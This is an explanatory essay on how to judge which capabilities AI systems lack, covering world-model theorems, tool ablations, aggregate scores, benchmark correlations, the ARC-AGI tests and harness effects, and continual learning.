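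For an event with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.37 at depth 5, 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. Even with a failure rate of 90%, an agent's behaviour on goals of depth 500 reveals the probability to within 0.10. Competence over long sequences of steps therefore requires more knowledge of the environment than near-perfect performance on short ones. Rare events are an exception. If an event happens 1% of the time, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

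Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the environment's transition probabilities are, so nobody could recover those probabilities from its behaviour. This is consistent with Brooks's robots, which reacted well to their surroundings without a map of them.

They also tested their method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

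#### How much this settles

The theorem supports listing prediction as an ability, but not requiring a separate module for it like the one in LeCun's design, because the theorem would also apply to an agent trained only with rewards if it performed well enough. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the proof doesn't establish that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

Real agents also see only part of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, and to agents that sometimes act at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes points out that the extended theorem applies even where every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals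 referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. How much hidden detail a useful agent must model is therefore still an open question.

The theorem also bears on a second entry, learning after training. Richens and colleagues argue that if nobody can learn an accurate model of a domain in advance, an agent isn't guaranteed to manage long tasks there and will have to do some of its learning while working there. Patel's laboratory, with its own way of preparing slides, is a plausible example. This is a better argument for learning after training than the observation that people do it.

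### When one ability can stand in for another

No comparable theorem exists for most entries, and a machine may not need everything a person needs. For example, people must remember a lot because looking things up is slow for them. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to artificial systems, and their scheme measures what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so.

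Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of substitutes. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strong ability masks a missing one. Their main example is using a very long context window in place of long-term memory. A developer can put an entire codebase in front of the model, which then appears to know the project. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

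Some arithmetic shows why length is a problem. Suppose that each step of a job adds 1,000 tokens to the record, and that the model takes in the whole record at every step. After $T$ steps it has read

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens, which is about 500 million for 1,000 steps and 50 billion for 10,000. A job ten times as long needs a hundred times as much reading. Developers can reduce the cost by storing intermediate calculations, or by compaction, which loses detail.

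Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is search. A model that can't reliably recall facts from its training can look them up, which hides both its poor access to what it already knows and its lack of a growing memory of its own experience. Poor recall matters less than they suggest, at least for an agent that is always online. A doctor who looks up a dose is no worse a doctor for it. The lack of memory is harder to get around, because a search can't find what a customer said last Tuesday unless somebody recorded it. If the agent writes that record and consults it well, the workaround begins to look like an ordinary form of memory.

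Whether compensating for a missing capability is good enough depends on the goal. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, a system without long-term storage falls short even if nobody notices the difference. For Goel's agent, which is meant to be useful, compensation should count if it still works at the length, cost and reliability the job requires. An assessor can test this by lengthening the job until the compensation fails or the job is as long as anyone needs.

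### Is it absent?

A low score on a hard benchmark rarely shows which ability a system lacks, because most tasks require several. For example, models scored 15 to 40 points higher on some visual puzzles when the puzzles were described in words. Without the second version, an assessor would have blamed the models' reasoning for what was largely a problem with their visual perception. A test can isolate an ability by making everything else as easy as possible, or by comparing two versions of a task that differ only in how much they require that ability.

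Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability with several tasks in different formats, because quirks of format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. A system that fails at planning in a multiple-choice test, a written answer and a simulated errand probably can't plan. If it fails only in the multiple-choice test, the format is a more likely cause.

Assessors can also check which abilities existing tests require. *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that rates each benchmark question on how much it requires each of 18 abilities, using written scales that draw on psychology. Assessors can use the ratings to detect when a supposed reasoning test mostly rewards knowledge, or when the questions models miss are also the ones that need the most background information.

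#### Equal conditions for people

A human baseline shows how a capable person would score and can reveal a faulty test. If educated adults also fail a supposedly easy memory task, the problem is something other than the machines' memory. The comparison is fair only if people and machines work under the same conditions, as Burnell and colleagues propose.

Tools are the biggest difficulty. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory for history. But Burnell and colleagues also doubt that assessors can keep testing the bare model without its tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be inseparable, and a result for the bare model wouldn't describe the product that people use. They prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they accept the awkward result that a model becomes more intelligent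 when somebody improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

An assessor who can switch tools off learns more by testing the system both with and without them than by testing only one way. The whole system's score shows whether users have a problem, and the score without a tool shows how much the system relied on it. Removing one tool at a time can still mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a client tells an agent about a preference on Monday, and the assessor asks about it on Friday. The agent has a file for notes and a searchable log of old conversations.

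| Notes file | Searchable log | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 96% |
| Off | On | 94% |
| On | Off | 93% |
| Off | Off | 2% |

Taking away both aids shows that the model remembers almost nothing of the preference. Taking away only one makes almost no difference, because the other makes up for it, and this wrongly suggests that the model remembers the preference itself. Testing every combination of five aids would take 32 runs, so assessors have to guess which ones overlap.

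#### Failure and elicitation

A system may also fail because the assessor did not elicit its best performance. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and the harness to bring out what a system can do. Anyone who had tested PaLM on school mathematics before Wei and colleagues put worked solutions into its prompt would have concluded that it lacked an ability it already had.

Success is stronger evidence than failure. A system that solves fresh problems of the right kind has the ability, at least in that setting, but a failure shows only that one way of asking didn't work. The best score anyone has obtained is therefore a lower limit on what the system can do.

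Richens and colleagues describe how their own method could miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent might have an accurate model of its environment but fail at long goals because it plans badly, and the method looks only at the agent's choices. A probe, which is a small program that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity, might find that knowledge. But its results could also suggest knowledge that the network lacks, because the probe may have learned it in its own training.

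A system can also fail by chance at a task it is capable of doing. If it succeeds one time in five, it has an 11% probability of failing ten attempts in a row, so a single failed run is poor evidence that the capability is missing.

Before concluding that a capability is missing, an assessor should try to elicit it without teaching it. Trying a few rewordings and a better harness is clearly fair. Giving a few worked examples is probably fair too, unless the ability being tested is learning from a few examples. Training the system on thousands of examples would amount to teaching the ability. There is no sharp line between these, so an assessor who claims that a capability is missing should report what they tried. The claim is most convincing when people who wanted the system to succeed, such as its developers, have tried and failed.

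High scores need checking as well, since a model may have seen the questions in training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions slightly or using different ones of the same kind. If the score then drops sharply, the model had probably learned the original questions without learning how to do the task.

### Does its absence hold back the whole?

A system can lack an ability that it needs and still have more urgent problems. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 on their ten abilities show how much the answer depends on arithmetic. As fractions of full marks, in the order of their table, the scores are

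$$0.9,\; 1,\; 1,\; 0.7,\; 0.4,\; 0,\; 0.4,\; 0.4,\; 0.6,\; 0.3$$

The zero is for memory storage and the last figure is for speed. The arithmetic mean of the ten scores is 0.57, which is the published total. The geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 because the memory storage score is 0.

Suppose one team raises memory storage from 0 to 0.5 and another raises speed from 0.3 to 0.8. Each adds half a point, which brings the arithmetic mean to 0.62. The first team's work also raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 0.57, while the second team's leaves it at 0. A funder using the geometric mean will therefore give all the money to the first team, but one using the arithmetic mean has no reason to prefer either.

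Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their total score. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. A system could score 90% overall yet have a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

#### Fourati's measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise between the two means. Both belong to a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

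$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores for the $n$ abilities. Any score below a tiny floor of 0.000001 counts as 0.000001, because a score of zero would break the calculation. With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weak scores even more. Fourati didn't want to choose one value of $p$, so the final measure is the average over all of them between −1 and 1:

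$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (Fourati used a total for GPT-5 that is one point higher than the one above.) Applying the formula to the two imaginary repairs gives:

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean, no floor | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as scored | 0.57 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Memory storage raised to 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
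| Speed raised to 0.8 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.26 |

The measure clearly favours the memory repair, while still giving the speed team some credit. But the 24% means little as a quantity, because it depends on the floor. With a floor of 0.01 instead of 0.000001, the same GPT-5 model would score about 36%. Nobody can measure an ability accurately enough to say whether "none" should mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

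The result also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. Fourati applied the geometric mean within each ability too, and got much lower scores. These are better evidence of a flaw in the method than of inflated published scores, which is how Fourati interpreted them. GPT-4 had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and none for culture, so its geometric mean for general knowledge was 6.3%, which greatly understates what it knew. If a list is divided finely enough, some item will score zero and dominate the mean.

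As an outside check, Fourati compares the 24% and 58% figures with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, which is closer to 24%. But percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by accident, and the puzzles don't require long-term memory.

#### Product or sum?

Adding up an agent's ability scores makes sense when it has a collection of separate jobs that each need one ability. A system that can't hear, for example, can't do transcription but can still do the other jobs. Multiplying the scores makes more sense for a single job that needs every ability at once, because one missing ability ruins the result.

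Most work lies in between. Suppose there are ten abilities, a system completely lacks one, and each job needs $k$ of them, picked at random. The share of jobs that don't involve the missing ability is

$$1 - \frac{k}{10}$$

When each job needs one ability, 90% of jobs are unaffected. That share falls to 70% when each job needs three abilities and 20% when each needs eight. GPT-5 had no long-term storage, yet many people found it useful, so a strict product can't describe ordinary use in 2025. Longer jobs tend to need more abilities, so the product is a better guide to the agent Goel has in mind than to a chatbot.

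An assessor can also test whether a missing ability limits an agent by supplying that ability by hand. To test whether memory holds an agent back on month-long projects, someone could read the project's history and give the agent each relevant fact when it needs it. If the agent then finishes most projects, poor memory was holding it back, but if it still fails, better memory alone won't help, however low its memory score. Evidence of this kind is scarce. Burnell and colleagues say researchers have not yet established how a weakness in each of their ten faculties affects performance in real work.

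### Do the scores move together?

All these tests treat the capabilities on a list as separate, but benchmark scores give some reason to doubt that they are. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) showed that a few underlying dimensions could describe the performance of about 100 public models. Families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training computation into capability. Scores on simpler tests that involved no action even predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent.

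The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and gives each model a single score. Epoch AI compares this score to an IQ and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, which charts the index.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much this number leaves out. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that captures most of what remains. The first sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as one would expect of a general capability. The second was barely distinguishable from chance, and the remaining variation looked like noise. The second sum was high for models that were good at operating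 a computer and other agent tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude.

In January 2026, Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

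#### Two explanations for a common factor

Epoch AI offers two explanations, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, there are many separate abilities, and companies pay to improve all of them because customers want them all.

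Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both depend on age, though neither affects the other. Emberson and Edelman warn of a similar effect in their data. Newer models trained with more computation beat older ones on nearly everything, so benchmark scores that cover many years will correlate strongly even if the abilities they measure are unrelated.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Scores on four benchmarks also became less closely correlated after reasoning models arrived, which is slight evidence for the same explanation.

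If the deep explanation were right, a long list of missing capabilities would be a poor guide to research, because every entry would result from the same shortage and the best way to fix any of them would be to make the model better in general. If the contingent explanation is right, somebody has to work on each capability, and any that nobody funds will stay missing.

A common factor can't show that no capability is missing, though. The data exclude any ability without a benchmark and, in effect, any ability on which every model scores zero, because a column of zeros can't correlate with anything. Agreement in rank also doesn't show how capable the models are, since they can rank in the same order on two tests while the best of them is superhuman on one and hopeless on the other. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but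 these can't show which field has advanced faster over the years, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

A more useful check is to plot scores for one item against the general index. If the scores rise with the index, general progress will probably close the gap. If they stay flat while the index rises, the item needs separate attention. Epoch AI similarly suggests finding an unusual test that no model has trained on and seeing whether scores on it follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what the models have trained on.

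The ten-ability scores allow a rough version of this check with only two models. The index rose by 28 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Mathematics went from 4 out of 10 to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

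## What happened when learning new tasks quickly became a public test?

Learning an unfamiliar task quickly has the fullest public record of the listed abilities, because François Chollet both defined it and built a test for it, which he replaced whenever models caught up. In his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it by giving the system enough practice. A Go program that has played millions of games may beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts in an afternoon.

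Goel's definition of intelligence, learning new skills from as few experiences as possible, is very close to this. So is the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI. The foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, defines AGI in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Two sets of puzzles

Chollet published his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and there are too few examples for statistical learning.

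Scores on ARC-AGI stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Making language models larger had barely helped. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so well that ARC Prize told readers to revise all their intuitions about AI, in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required combining several rules, so a puzzle took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on it in December 2025, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

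Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as bare numbers, without mentioning the test or any colours. In its reasoning, the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the test does. The foundation concluded that the training data contained plenty of ARC puzzles, though it couldn't tell whether Google had put them there deliberately or how much they helped.

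### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. A model gets a prompt with instructions to play the game and try to win, but no description of what winning involves.

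The foundation describes four abilities a player needs, which can be seen in one of the games, cd82. The player has to press keys to find out what they do (exploration) and work out how turning a bucket affects where the paint goes (modelling). It also has to guess that the picture in the corner is something to copy (goal-setting), then turn and dip the bucket in the right order, correcting any mistakes (planning and execution). Every game needs all four abilities, so the score doesn't measure them separately. Most of the lists of missing capabilities include some of these under other names.

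The designers left letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They considered two games too alike if they could write one program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They published only 25 of the games, which are easier than the rest. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for the foundation's competition.

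To measure how well people do, the foundation paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Successful attempts took a median of 8 minutes. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that somebody solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

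#### How the scoring works

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took, and uses the person in the middle as the baseline. If that person took $h$ actions and the agent took $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but no game can count for more than 100%. Later levels are harder, so level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. An invented game with five levels might go like this:

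| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0 | 5 |

The weighted average is 4.03 divided by 15, or 27%, although the agent finished four of the five levels. If it had matched the baseline's pace on those four, it would have scored 67%.

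Only moves in the game count toward the score, so a model can think for any length of time before each one. The scoring also ignores everything the model did before the game began, including practice on similar games. Chollet's definition would take that practice into account.

### What went wrong below 1%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5%. In games with five levels, an agent could get about the same score by completing only the first level of four games out of 55, at the baseline's pace. The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%.

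The games record every move, which makes failures easy to study. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare 160 attempts with these strategies, and checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, a model noticed an effect but didn't work out how to use it. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified a key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and had observed another key pouring the paint by its sixth, but it never connected the two.

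The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Sometimes they won despite misunderstanding the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often named the right idea but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing.

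This analysis led OpenAI to look at its own models' attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

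OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept and with compaction, as in OpenAI's own products. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. The harness may therefore have partly caused GPT-5.5's habit of starting over. That explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because it stuck too firmly to its wrong theories.

### Two harnesses

Scores on the semi-private games had begun to rise even in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% there in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model on 24 July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize tested it in two ways and reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

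The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide what to write down for its next turn. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long records. This score measures how well the model plays with the memory features its maker designed, a setup closer to what a customer would use.

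Later models show a similar difference. The Standard scores for the last three models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and their higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal attributes the higher scores of the Google and OpenAI models to an adapter, which presumably also explains Fable 5.2's.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | With provider's memory features |
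|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap matters because many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage did this, and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. That is still a rise of 55 points on the same harness. Astra also leads by a wide margin when both models have memory features, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with them even on the easier public games. The adapter explains much of Astra's final score, but the model itself also improved greatly.

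With the adapter, Astra did almost as well when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", scoring 96.7%. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort. Keeping a good record of the game evidently helped more than thinking harder about each move. It also saved money, since the 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

#### Was the adapter fair?

A harness can contain so much advice that its designer, rather than the model, is effectively playing the game. ARC Prize saw this when it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

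Retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about games. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting general settings that are available to every user of a company's API and weren't developed for this test. TNW points out that Astra's adapter uses documented features any developer can call, and Google's model soon gained even more from an adapter of its own. The objection reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that rival developers had no access to Astra's adapter, therefore has little force now as a complaint about OpenAI. Different adapters do make companies harder to compare, so ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score.

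### How Astra played

Astra was much better than earlier models at reducing a game to a few rules, which GPT-5.5 had failed to do. Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, whether it is carrying anything, and its direction. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, including Opus 5, which turned games into algebra. But it found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

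The notes only partly explain the best score, because the adapter preserves hidden reasoning that ARC Prize can't read. When Astra could also run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what it saw.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had learned the rules, it generally needed no more actions than a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

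However, Astra was far less cost-efficient than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid the testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition concerns experience, not money, so the cost doesn't count against the result, but it would matter to an employer.

### Did the gap close?

By the foundation's own standard, a system beat the test in about six months. The paper defined beating it as matching human efficiency on private games the system had never seen. Astra did this on the semi-private set, and models from Google and Anthropic soon came close, so the result probably doesn't depend on a trick that only one company had.

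Not every model has matched this achievement. In the foundation's list for November, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.8% on the same tests. If these models ran without an adapter, the harness may account for some of the difference. Even so, a model can evidently become very good at the puzzles without learning to explore a game.

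ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone, but it said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite end. A new employee often has to cope with changing rules, vague goals and feedback that arrives weeks later. The games also don't test whether a model remembers a month later what it learned.

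A harder doubt is whether a model has practised on similar games. ARC Prize warned in its paper that a developer could generate large numbers of lookalike games and train a model on them. Such a model would need few actions in the test because it had already taken a great many in training, so its score would overstate its intelligence as Chollet defines it. There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says in a footnote that the two changed settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement covers only the harness, not the training.

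Astra's other results fit either view. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, it scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9. One would expect practice on similar games to produce a huge gain on one test and almost none on a general index. But OpenAI also reports a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, and such practice would hardly explain those gains. The index may contain few tasks in which a model must explore. Many of the human testers must also have had practice from playing video games.

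The private games give some protection, because the designers deliberately made them different from the public ones and rejected near-copies. Testing the same models on new games from designers with different habits would be a better check. If the models do equally well on those, it won't matter much how they learned.

### How a gap becomes a target

In 2019, a company could agree with "the efficiency of acquiring skills" as a definition and then ignore it. ARC-AGI-3 turned that definition into a program that returns a score, so the bottom-up loop of testing and improving current systems could start. OpenAI's discovery about the harness was one round of that loop, and it began with an account from outside the company of why GPT-5.5 had failed.

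Publicity and prize money brought in many more people. The foundation offered $2 million in prizes for 2026, including midway awards for open-source solutions (ARC Prize, 2026). Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests. The best system in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. In the preview contest a year earlier, which used fewer games, the winner scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen.

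Ideas also move from harnesses into products, as the foundation's paper predicted. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which led to OpenAI's o1. The same may be happening with memory. The Duke harness let a model use code to search the record of its own moves, and in September OpenAI gave Astra an experimental feature in Codex for keeping notes and searching earlier context windows. OpenAI may well have developed this feature independently, since coding agents have the same trouble with long records.

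Developers can train AI systems on the same automatic score that makes a gap easy to study. For example, they can use a win in a game as a reward in reinforcement learning. A good test therefore helps to close the gap but also makes it harder to know what closed it. ARC Prize responds by continuing to make new tests. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months and ARC-AGI-3 six months. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

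Over time, the capabilities still listed as missing will tend to be those that no program can score, even if they are not the hardest for a machine to acquire. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to release in early 2027, is supposed to test invention, meaning tasks that need a new idea. Its designers will need a way to score whether an idea is new and whether it is good, which a game engine cannot do by checking for a win.

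## Can current agents learn from experience on the job?

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to learn each game while playing it, but can then forget what it learned because the next game has different rules. Employees have to remember what they learn, since a bookkeeper may need in June something they found out about a client in March. Continual learning is the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge and skills after deployment without losing old ones.

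Continual learning is the ability that people most often say AI lacks. Of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, it was the only one on which GPT-5 got zero, and Sutton's OaK design depends on it. A 2025 keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, begins by noting that researchers often call it a major missing component. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) reports a growing sense that it is one of the largest gaps between humans and AI. One reason it comes up so often is that anyone who uses a chatbot for a long project runs into the problem. Another is that continual learning could make up for other gaps, since an employer could teach the system whatever it couldn't yet do.

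### Patel's saxophone student

Patel made the best-known version of the argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these jobs. He was more bothered that they stayed at five. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience.

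He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Patel found that models improved within a session. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs, the model made useful suggestions for the next one, but it had lost that understanding by the next session. Summaries helped only partly. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, fewer than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. His December 2025 dilemma, about whether it makes sense to train skills into models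 beforehand, rests on the same view of what makes workers valuable.

In a reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of this but doubted that people learn in a fundamentally different way from models. He suggested that people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but both gaps were shrinking. He also thought that most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. He argued that coding agents in 2025 fell short of an engineer given three hours mainly because they got confused or acted badly, which better memory wouldn't have fixed.

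### Why new training erases old knowledge

A company could let a released model go on training on whatever happens in use. The trouble is that a network keeps everything it knows in the same weights. Each step of training on a new task B changes the weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w)$$

where $L_B$ is the error on task B and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The error on an older task A appears nowhere in this formula, so nothing stops the step from making it worse.

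A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose its output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and task A requires the answer 2 for the input (1, 1). The weights (1, 1) give the right answer. The network is then trained on task B, which requires the answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, this training changes only $w_1$, which rises to 3. The network now solves task B but answers 4 on task A. It had enough capacity to solve both tasks, with the weights (3, −1), but training on B alone could not reach those weights because it left $w_2$ unchanged.

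Researchers described this problem in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), and now call it catastrophic forgetting. The most obvious remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, replay would lead to (3, −1). For a large language model, replay means training again on a good deal of old text with every update, which takes a lot of computation. Other remedies discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or add new weights for each new task. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) write that the field still lacks a theory of when and why continual learning fails, and they propose one for wide networks.

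People also forget, but usually gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the usual explanation from neuroscience, that the brain divides learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

### Keeping experience in notes and context

Today's agents avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone. *Continual Learning Exam* describes any learning agent with one formula:

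$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for everything the harness stores, $e$ for the latest experience, and $U$ for the rule that turns experience into changes. In current products, only $s$ changes during use, through notes that the harness puts back into the context window when they look relevant.

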